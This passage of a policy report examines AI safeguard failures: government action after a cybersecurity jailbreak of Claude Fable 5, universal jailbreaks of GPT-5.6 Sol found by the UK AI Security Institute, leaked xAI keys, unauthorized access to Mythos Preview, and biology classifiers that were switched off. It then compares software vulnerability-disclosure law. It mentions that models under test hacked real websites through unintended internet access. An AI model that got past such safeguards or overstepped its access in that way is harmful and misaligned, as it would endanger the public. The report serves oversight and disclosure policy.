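The order also didn't fit the danger well. It applied only to foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a security team in London lost access to the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. Perhaps the department used export controls because it had no power designed for this situation.

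Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The two sides therefore differed mostly over how much evidence a government needs to block one and who gets to examine that evidence.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about the recall. Officials had reason to act quickly on the Thursday night, when they knew little. That reason weakened once anyone could run the same requests through GPT-5.5 and compare the answers, yet the controls lasted 18 days. The government may have had information it did not disclose. Politics may also have influenced the decision. Axios describes the order as an extension of a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic, and Kahn cites an unnamed source who said the White House disliked the company's choice of Moussouris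 as a reviewer because of her perceived politics.

### How Anthropic and the government settled it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Techopedia says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the Commerce Department shut down the model even though the department's own experts thought highly of its protections.

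The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction was too strong if the 99% figure is right, but the second came true.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. So for the examples in the Amazon report, the fix mostly changes which model answers. It would help more with harder code, where Fable 5 might find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

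In the settlement, Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and to "notify appropriate government counterparts". It would share the resulting safeguards so that the government could test them, and hand over its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. The promise goes further than California's and New York's incident laws because it can apply to a jailbreak that nobody has used.

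The promise is also much looser than a law. Anthropic set no deadline and did not define "significant". It classed the Amazon finding as minor, so the promise, read literally, might not have required it to report the jailbreak that led to the shutdown. After June, the company would probably report such a finding anyway. The severity scale it drafted with other companies could eventually provide a threshold for reporting, and a new reporting programme for outside researchers should bring it more findings to assess.

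### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI worked with the government on GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it to the public. A source told Axios that this work began before the Fable 5 shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI began a limited preview at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the preview had about 20 partners, each approved by the government.

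CAISI ran further tests, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

Britain's AISI had meanwhile tested the safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then changed the system. According to OpenAI's summary in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some got the model to carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often developed the jailbreaks within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking.

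A good jailbreak may give an attacker nearly the full strength of the model. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, when OpenAI used the best jailbreak it found. It solved 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The last result applies only to that jailbreak, so it does not show how well the safeguards would work against AISI's jailbreaks or new ones.

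OpenAI, like other developers, worries most about universal jailbreaks, and it expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. By OpenAI's reasoning, AISI had found the kind of failure that matters most, and much more than the kind the Amazon researchers had found.

OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated all the findings of four private testing organisations, which had also attacked the model since 3 June. Of AISI's findings, it says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks", and it adds that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The underlying weakness may therefore remain.

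Testing of GPT-5.5 had gone similarly. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

As in 2025, AISI had help that no real attacker would get, a point OpenAI stresses. This time the help included the exact wording of the policies and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal might need far longer to find the same jailbreaks.

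This argument is convincing about how hard a jailbreak is to find, but much less so about how dangerous it is once found. After someone has written down a working method, another person may be able to copy it without seeing the classifier's labels.

### Why no comparable order followed

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers | UK AI Security Institute |
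| Kind of jailbreak | Narrow, and minor by Anthropic's grading | Universal for cybersecurity |
| What the model did | Found known and planted flaws, with one exploit demonstration | Completed long tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Special access to the safeguards | None reported | Extensive |
| Status of the model | Public for two days when Amazon called officials | Not yet public |
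| Repair | New classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts | Work on the specific jailbreaks, with similar ones expected |
| US government's response | Export controls for 18 days | Limited preview for 13 days, then clearance |

The US government did respond to the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol by restricting the model. Fortune (2026) describes the staggered release as an attempt to keep advanced cyber capabilities away from criminals and hostile states. OpenAI had agreed to wait, so officials could keep the public from using the model without issuing an order. The Fable 5 shutdown had also shown developers what might happen if they refused. But the restriction ended while AISI still expected to find more universal jailbreaks, and officials do not seem to have explained publicly why that was acceptable.

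The difference in capability is the best justification for treating the two bypasses differently. OpenAI rated Sol below its highest level of cyber risk after finding that it could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without human help. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for the older GPT-5.5, but it never finished a second simulation with stronger defences. According to Kahn, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulations that AISI uses, though these may not be the same two. A complete bypass of Sol's safeguards would probably give an attacker less capability than a complete bypass of Fable 5's.

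That justification depends on judging a jailbreak by the model behind the safeguards. Judging it by the abilities it actually released gives a different answer. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report, whereas AISI's jailbreaks seem to have released nearly all the hacking ability of a model stronger than GPT-5.5. The first approach makes sense for a government that fears what attackers might discover next, but the second is better for deciding how serious a particular discovery is. By that second measure, the government gave its harshest response to the less serious finding.

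How each finding was reported probably mattered too. AISI gave its jailbreaks to OpenAI engineers, who could reproduce them, change the system and ask for another round of testing. Amazon's report went to senior political officials by telephone, with a warning about national security, when the model was already in public use. The officials had to judge a technical claim overnight, and by their account the developer was dismissing it. OpenAI has not said whether US officials saw AISI's results before clearing the launch.

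Anthropic had warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt releases across the industry. Releases continued, but only because the government did not hold GPT-5.6 Sol to that standard. Its series of universal jailbreaks would otherwise have kept it off the market.

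## Broken access controls, inactive classifiers, and how to tell whether anyone used the gap

The jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depended on prompting, and people could argue about how much they had unlocked. Other safeguards fail without clever prompting, because a stranger gets hold of a key or a classifier isn't running. The newsletter author thezvi (2026) suspects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is common. If told that someone had got past a model's classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had done it without a jailbreak.

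Access controls are easier to judge than refusals. Anthropic described the Amazon finding in two ways within three weeks because it was debatable whether helping someone repair code was a failure. An access rule specifies who may use which model, so it has failed if anyone outside the approved group sends the model a question, whatever the question is. The developer's records may show which account or key the person used.

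Whether a classifier was running is also a yes-or-no question, provided the developer has decided which traffic it should cover. Developers exempt some users on purpose. Under its 2025 safeguards plan, for example, Anthropic let some users work with models whose output the classifiers did not restrict. An unfiltered conversation is therefore a failure only if the user was not supposed to be exempt.

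### Two leaked keys at xAI

Programs usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface) and identify themselves with a key, a secret string of characters tied to an account. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian, a security firm that looks for leaked credentials, warned an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI that such a key was exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

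According to *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs*, a repost from the news site KrebsOnSecurity, xAI told the firm to report the matter through its bug bounty. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. The key had given access to unreleased and private models, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that some of them seemed custom-made for working with internal data from Musk's companies.

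Another key leaked on 13 July, when Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published a script containing a key to more than four dozen xAI models, as KrebsOnSecurity reported the next day. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* says that he reportedly removed it soon after an email alerted him, but that the key still worked the following day. Anyone who copies a key before it is deleted from a web page can keep using it until the company revokes it.

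It is unclear whether the exposed models would have given an attacker more dangerous help than the public versions of Grok, so these leaks are better examples of broken access controls than of increased danger. The first leak also lasted far longer than necessary. The key kept working for 59 days after GitGuardian's first warning, which went only to the employee.

### The guessed address of Claude Mythos Preview

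The access control on Mythos Preview mattered more, because Anthropic had restricted the model out of concern that it could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The people who got in on the day of its announcement belonged to a private Discord channel where they gathered information about unreleased models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

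Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April 2026, when the group still had access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, backed by screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication the activity had spread further.

This was exploitation, since people without permission had used the model regularly for about two weeks, although no harm is known. Bloomberg's source said they had not used it for cyberattacks, but a source who belonged to the group would have had an obvious reason to say so. The screenshots and the demonstration could prove that the group had access, but not what its members had done with it on other days.

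### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic itself disclosed a larger failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The company has people, many recruited through outside vendors, talk with its models and rate the answers. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms these workers used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

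The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), the logging of the classifiers' alerts, which might have revealed the failure. The raw conversations were still stored, but nobody was checking them for this problem.

Many vendors also did not screen workers well enough to stop even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

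An outside tip that April led Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it extended to Mythos Preview, which was running without biology classifiers that could block anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. These contractors may or may not have been connected to the Discord group. Both cases involved contractors and the same model in the same month, but the Discord group had guessed an address rather than obtained a key.

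Defence in depth failed on these platforms because vetting, blocking and alerts were all weak or absent at the same time. Someone who got a job with a vendor had little to stop them except the model's own refusals.

Anthropic called the classifier gap an issue and said that finding it pointed to an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its previous risk report, from February, which had not covered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In that report, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low. It now says the risk was low, a change prompted by a failure that nobody is known to have exploited. Anyone who relied on the February rating had an incomplete assessment for six months.

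### What Anthropic's search found

To find out whether anyone had exploited the missing classifiers, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

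They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The Next Web cites no outside check of this conclusion, and notes that the trust with the power to demand an external review of the risk reports had not done so.

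The search is much better evidence than an assurance alone, but its result depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation. FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that human labellers had identified. Sonnet 5 had a different task and may have done it far better. It also checked what people typed, so a request disguised to seem innocent could have gone undetected even if the answer was dangerous.

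The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger weakness. According to Anthropic's footnote, a red-teaming job was one way a malicious person could have got access, and the job consists of asking for dangerous things. If one of the 378 transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including it. Even then, the reader might not have noticed, because a would-be poisoner and a diligent tester can ask the same questions. Reading all 378 would have fixed the sampling problem, but to tell the two apart, Anthropic would have had to compare the transcripts with what each worker had been assigned to do.

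Anthropic also reviewed the logs of the contractors who had obtained the key. Thezvi agrees that they probably did not use Mythos Preview for biological weapons, and worries more about distillation, which here means training another model on Mythos Preview's answers. That model could acquire some of Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A search for questions about pathogens would not detect this, because the answers to harmless questions can also be useful training material.

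### Why a jailbreak is harder to trace than a login

A developer that knows which key has leaked can list every request made with it, but the list does not necessarily identify who made them. GitGuardian told xAI that the key gave access "with the identity of the user", so a stranger's requests would have appeared in the logs under the employee's name. xAI could try to separate the stranger's requests from the employee's by internet address, time of day or choice of model.

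There is no such list for a jailbreak, because the user has an ordinary, authorized account and the evidence is in the meaning of the text. If a classifier missed a request when the user sent it, running the same classifier over the logs will probably miss it again, so the developer needs a better detector. Anthropic planned for this in 2025 with more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline, where they can be slower because no user is waiting.

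A tester's report makes the search easier, because the developer then knows what to look for. A developer could also run a classifier like the one Anthropic trained after the Amazon report over stored conversations. It would find people who had used the same technique, but might miss someone who had exploited the same weakness in a different way. It would also flag many programmers who had asked Fable 5 to fix their code for ordinary reasons. The developer could tell from the log that all these users had got past the safeguard, but not which of them, if any, meant to attack somebody.

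The absence of alarms proves little until a developer has searched for misuse. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had hacked real websites on three occasions during tests in which they had unintended access to the internet. Thezvi points out that the company noticed only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The intrusions were carried out by models under test rather than by users, but if Anthropic had honestly said in June that it knew of none, that would not have been evidence that none had happened.

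In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, US lawmakers asked the company whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The same questions are worth asking whenever a developer says that nobody used a gap.

Developers' statements about misuse differ in how much checking they imply. On the night of the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had not received a disclosure of a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". This described what others had told Anthropic, which is a weaker claim than that it had searched its logs and found nothing.

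In a threat intelligence report that September, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 involving Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The report did not name the more capable Fable and Mythos models, which is some reassurance, but Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected, and for eleven months it had no alerts from the feedback platforms.

### How far back the records go

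A developer can search only the records it has kept. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was long enough for the Amazon finding. The model became public on 9 June, so records from its first day would have lasted until 9 July, which gave Anthropic time to search the model's whole public history.

Older flaws are harder to investigate because the earliest logs may have been deleted. The imaginary developer's biology classifier has a gap from 2 March, which a tester finds on 10 April. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days, it can search back to 11 March but can't check the first nine days of the gap. If the conversations on Anthropic's feedback platforms had been kept for only 30 days, a search in April 2026 would have covered about one month out of eleven. Assuming an even rate of use, roughly 120 million of the 133 million exchanges would have been gone.

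Developers have no records of some traffic. They keep none for customers who use a model without data retention, as some can with Fable 5.1, and they receive none when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. If customers hold the logs, the developer needs their cooperation to search them.

The more likely a search is to catch misuse, the stronger the evidence when it finds none. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that someone misused a gap. If a search would catch nine cases of misuse in ten and it finds none, the official should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the developer has kept only a tenth of the records, the same search would catch fewer than one case in ten, and finding none should lower the estimate only to about 18%. The developer could truthfully announce "no evidence of misuse" in both situations.

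Storing conversations for longer would make such announcements more meaningful, but it would also risk the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Users ask models about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets. A year of stored conversations would attract thieves, and most of it would never help anyone find an attacker.

### Who should have to show what

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, puts the burden of proof on the organisation that held the data. Under its breach notification rule, a hospital must treat any unpermitted access to unsecured patient records as a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that someone compromised the information. It must consider at least what the records contained, who gained access to them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the hospital has since reduced the risk. The rule exempts some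 honest mistakes by staff. A hospital without good logs will find it hard to show that nobody viewed the records, and will usually have to notify the patients.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is somewhat similar. It requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The same approach works fairly well for the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview. Regulators could ask how dangerous the model was, who had gained access, whether the transcripts contained usable attack code, and what Anthropic had done to stop the access. Based on what was public on 21 April, Anthropic would have struggled to show a low probability of misuse, because the group still had access and the investigation was unfinished.

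HIPAA's presumption carries over badly to an ordinary discovered jailbreak. It applies once someone has accessed records without permission, and it determines what to assume about the consequences. It does not require a hospital that discovers a security gap to assume that someone used it. When a bounty hunter reports a jailbreak, the only person known to have used it had permission. To cover this case, a law would have to presume that someone else had also used the jailbreak, merely because it existed. Every model probably has a jailbreak that someone could find, so every developer would always be under that presumption.

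The feedback platforms are an intermediate case because people had used the models without the classifiers 133 million times, but it was unclear what they had asked for. A presumption of misuse would be reasonable there, and a developer would need roughly the kind of evidence in Anthropic's review to rebut it. The review would probably be enough, though an official might first ask someone to read the 348 red-teaming transcripts outside the sample.

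Putting the burden of proof on the developer would also encourage it to keep good records. If a law requires a report only when the developer knows that someone used the gap, as European product-security law does for flaws that attackers are exploiting, a company that keeps few records will have little to report. If the law instead presumed use unless the developer could show otherwise, good records could spare it a report. The objection is that developers would then store everyone's conversations for as long as possible, and much of the harm would fall on customers with confidential data.

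A narrower presumption would reduce that pressure. It could apply only to traffic affected when someone bypassed an access control without permission or a required classifier was not running. Developers could also keep some records without keeping conversations. For example, a company might delete the text after 30 days but keep a count of the exchanges each classifier checked on each platform. The count would not reveal a jailbreak that the classifier missed, but a count of zero on Anthropic's feedback platforms could have exposed the problem in May 2025.

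## How software security separates vulnerabilities from incidents

Software companies have decades of experience with flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. They usually work privately with the person who found the flaw to fix it, and tell the public once they have a fix. European and American law mostly lets companies decide how to handle a flaw until an attacker exploits it. China requires companies to report every flaw to the state.

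### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular home router lets in anyone who types a long enough password. She could tell the manufacturer and negotiate in private, which *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) calls direct disclosure. But the manufacturer might ignore her, and nobody else would know. She could instead publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure. Researchers adopted this partly to deter vendors from ignoring them, but it gives attackers the method before anyone has a patch.

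Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two, and most of the industry now follows it. The researcher privately sends the manufacturer or an intermediary a report with enough detail to reproduce the trick. The manufacturer acknowledges the report and checks which of its routers have the flaw. She then keeps quiet for an embargo period while the manufacturer prepares a patch. AI Frontiers describes the traditional embargo as lasting a few months, during which the finder may privately warn other affected companies. The manufacturer then releases the patch with a public advisory for owners on what was wrong and how to update. If the embargo ends without a patch, she can publish anyway.

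The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has acted as an intermediary since 1988, receiving reports, coordinating fixes among affected vendors and publishing advisories. In Europe, the 2022 directive on network and information security (NIS2) assigns similar work to national computer security incident response teams, which contact vendors, help finders and negotiate disclosure timing when a flaw affects several companies. Vendors have two international standards for their part of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaw between those steps.

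The router flaw would normally get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Having a number doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Ruohonen and Timmers list three conditions for inclusion: the flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code to exploit it, and there must be clear instructions for dealing with it.

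An attempted attack on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, can be enough evidence, but scanning networks for the flaw is not. A flaw can therefore move from the first catalogue to the second without any victims, but only if someone has tried to exploit it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction between vulnerabilities and incidents and attaches legal duties to it. The Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the full technical requirements apply.

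The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability, which it defines as one with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. According to the European Commission's page on the Act, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform.

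If only the researcher has used the router trick, the manufacturer does not have to report anything. The Act's introductory paragraphs, called recitals, help people interpret it. Under Recital 68, flaws that people discover without malicious intent, in good-faith testing or investigation, "should not be subject to mandatory notification". This mostly confirms what the definition already implies, because a good-faith tester is not a malicious actor.

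Manufacturers must also report severe incidents. The recital describes these as incidents that affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the risk to users or other people. Its example is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. The manufacturer would have to report this even if no customer had yet installed the bad update.

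Neither duty requires proof that anyone was hurt, so the Act applies earlier than the AI laws usually do. A jailbreak law modelled on the Cyber Resilience Act would still exempt the bounty hunter's discovery, and it would leave out the curious student, who had no malicious purpose. But it could cover the stranger who obtained instructions for a toxin in order to poison somebody and then lost interest. Copying the software rule would therefore require more reports than California does, though both exempt good-faith discoveries.

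The Act may not apply to most chatbots. Ruohonen and Timmers note that it excludes cloud computing, and most people use frontier models on the developer's computers. Its definition would also need to change to cover jailbreaks. The recital refers to a security breach that affects users or other people, but someone who jailbreaks a model to learn about toxins may not breach anyone's security.

Ruohonen and Timmers find another weakness in the words "reliable evidence", because the Act doesn't specify whose evidence counts. Manufacturers who judge this alone could report too little. They expect some correction from outside, since public authorities and other organisations also watch for attacks and might have evidence that a manufacturer didn't report.

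NIS2 also defines a near miss, which is an event that could have compromised data or services but that somebody prevented from doing so. If an attacker tried the router trick and the manufacturer's own monitoring stopped him, that would be a near miss, whereas the AI Incident Database would usually not record an attack that a built-in safeguard contained. The researcher's discovery fits the definition less well, because she was not endangering anyone's data. She could still report it to the authorities, because the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a vulnerability, a threat, an incident or a near miss.

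### CIRCIA and its exclusion for testers

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is aimed at organisations that suffer attacks, such as hospitals and power companies. They would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. These duties are not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

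The reporting rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 covers only incidents with actual effects. CIRCIA's definition of an incident leaves out the "imminent" danger that FISMA includes, so a company would not normally have to report a blocked phishing email, or a missing password that it cancelled before anyone used it. CISA acknowledged that some other regulations require reports of potential harm or of a newly identified vulnerability, and that there are good policy reasons for both approaches, but it concluded that Congress had chosen the narrower one.

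CIRCIA also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith "in response to a specific request" by the system's owner or operator. If a hospital hires a firm to test its defences and the firm accidentally takes the patient records offline for a day, the hospital doesn't have to report it. CISA reads the exclusion as also covering bug bounty researchers, provided the owner announced the programme before the incident. A tester who finds a flaw without disrupting anything doesn't need the exclusion, because no reportable incident has occurred.

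The European recital depends on the finder's intentions, so it would cover an independent researcher who meant well but had no invitation. The American exclusion would not cover her because it depends on permission, and if she accidentally took down the hospital's records, the hospital would have to report it. The US government does consider intention elsewhere. Its definition of good-faith security research, as quoted by Krebs on Security, requires the researcher to test solely in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make such systems safer.

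### China's two-day rule

China's vulnerability rules apply as soon as a vendor learns of a flaw. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*), which took effect on 1 September 2021. Vendors must share all vulnerability reports with the industry ministry within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). Lawfare says this duty falls on researchers, but The Record's summary of the individual articles places it on vendors. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists a two-day duty, which it places on network operators.

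Parts of the rules resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure. Companies must set up a way to receive reports and must keep logs for at least six months, and the government encourages them to pay rewards. But the ministry would hear about the router flaw within two days, when the manufacturer might still be working out which routers have it.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US CIRCIA, as proposed | China's 2021 rules |
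|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers | Critical infrastructure organisations | Vendors |
| What triggers a report | Malicious exploitation, or a severe incident | A substantial incident with actual effects | Any reported flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 72 hours | Two days |
| Flaw known only from good-faith testing | Voluntary | No report | Compulsory |

According to B2B Cyber Security, an Atlantic Council report warns that China controls several hacker groups and can immediately use the reported flaws for attacks. The think tank's experts also assume that the steady supply of zero-days, flaws for which the vendor has no fix yet, comes from the ministry's database. That assumption falls short of tracing attacks to the database. The warning is plausible even without it, because a government that receives every flaw before the patch could warn defenders or attack them, and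 neither the vendor nor the finder could check which it had done.

### Why unused flaws usually stay out of compulsory reports

Even a government that doesn't want to attack anyone has to keep such a collection safe. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw only once attackers have exploited it. Even so, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an article on an unofficial guide to the Act, calls the resulting registry "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. A register of every unfixed flaw would be larger and would include many flaws that a thief didn't already know about.

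The EU limits this danger by letting a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, for example when the manufacturer expects to have a fix soon. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, what the product is in general terms, and the general nature of the exploit. Some companies and member states had feared that details would spread unnecessarily. Ruohonen and Timmers think the resulting conditions are so loose that, in principle, most cases could qualify for a delay.

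It makes sense to treat exploited and unused flaws differently. At least one attacker already knows about an exploited flaw, so a confidential report reveals little, and the authority can help look for victims. If only the researcher and the manufacturer know about the router flaw, each additional person they tell could leak it. The authority may also be able to do little before a patch exists, because warning router owners would alert attackers too.

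Penalties are another reason for restraint. A company that expected a fine for every flaw it reported might stop looking for them. A researcher who feared prosecution might keep a flaw secret or sell it. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals note that such information can sell for high prices on the black market. They encourage governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, and allow for bug bounties as a lawful way to pay them.

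But this is an argument against punishing people for what they report, and reporting can be mandatory without such punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report, and requires authorities to remove identifying details. They also describe a risk that would remain without fines. An attacker could break into a company just to force it to file a report, hoping the report would reveal its secrets.

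The main argument for compulsory reports is that vendors sometimes conceal flaws or delay fixing them. A router manufacturer could ignore the researcher for a year, or fix the flaw without telling anyone, in which case an owner who puts off updates would never learn that this one is important. Ruohonen and Timmers call such undisclosed fixes silent patching and note that the Cyber Resilience Act's compulsory reports don't cover them.

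Under coordinated disclosure, the finder's ability to publish limits how long a vendor can keep a reported flaw secret. An independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, a case AI Frontiers cites as a reminder of what happens when vendors threaten researchers or break promises to them. This pressure is part of why lawmakers can leave unexploited flaws alone. Officials don't need to know about a flaw in a router, for example, because the manufacturer expects the public to learn of it eventually.

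### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Some safeguard failures fit this system easily. A leaked key or a classifier that someone switched off by mistake has a definite cause that the developer can remove. The CVE catalogue also contains flaws in products built around AI models. Pustozerova and colleagues list several, including ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

Jailbreaks fit this framework less well because fixing one often leaves related methods open. A corrected router will reject the long password however the attacker types it. After OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the AI Security Institute had found in GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. However, a developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, while some router owners never install patches.

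Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. AI Frontiers quotes Google as saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which Google gives as a reason not to handle them through a disclosure programme. The article replies that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a developer could block one class within days and still face others for years. If so, Google can reasonably expect jailbreaks to keep appearing, but that is a weak reason not to accept reports of the ones people have found.

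An incomplete fix also makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. Publishing the router flaw after the patch helps owners, and attackers can then use it only against people who haven't updated. Publishing a jailbreak in full after a partial fix could show attackers where to look for the next one. The finder's threat to publish is also weaker. If a developer did nothing about a jailbreak that gave reliable help with a biological weapon, the finder could hardly post the prompt in protest, because the model's users would have no patch to install and the people in danger might not use the model at all.

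A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Software has the same problem when many products contain the same component, as with Log4Shell, and intermediaries such as CERT/CC have experience arranging joint fixes. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list the components in their products, which helps them find out whether they are affected. But no such list would show which AI models share a weakness. Someone has to try the jailbreak on each model, and a developer who hasn't been told about it may not know to test for it. How to determine whether AI vulnerabilities generalise is an open research problem, according to Pustozerova and colleagues.

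Cataloguing jailbreaks would be difficult as well. A software advisory can list the affected versions so that administrators can check their own. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 and its biology classifier in August without changing the model's name, so an entry for "Fable 5" would need a date to show which classifiers were in place. The cataloguers would also have to decide what counts as one jailbreak, since FAR.AI's 697 successful combinations might need 697 entries or only a handful.

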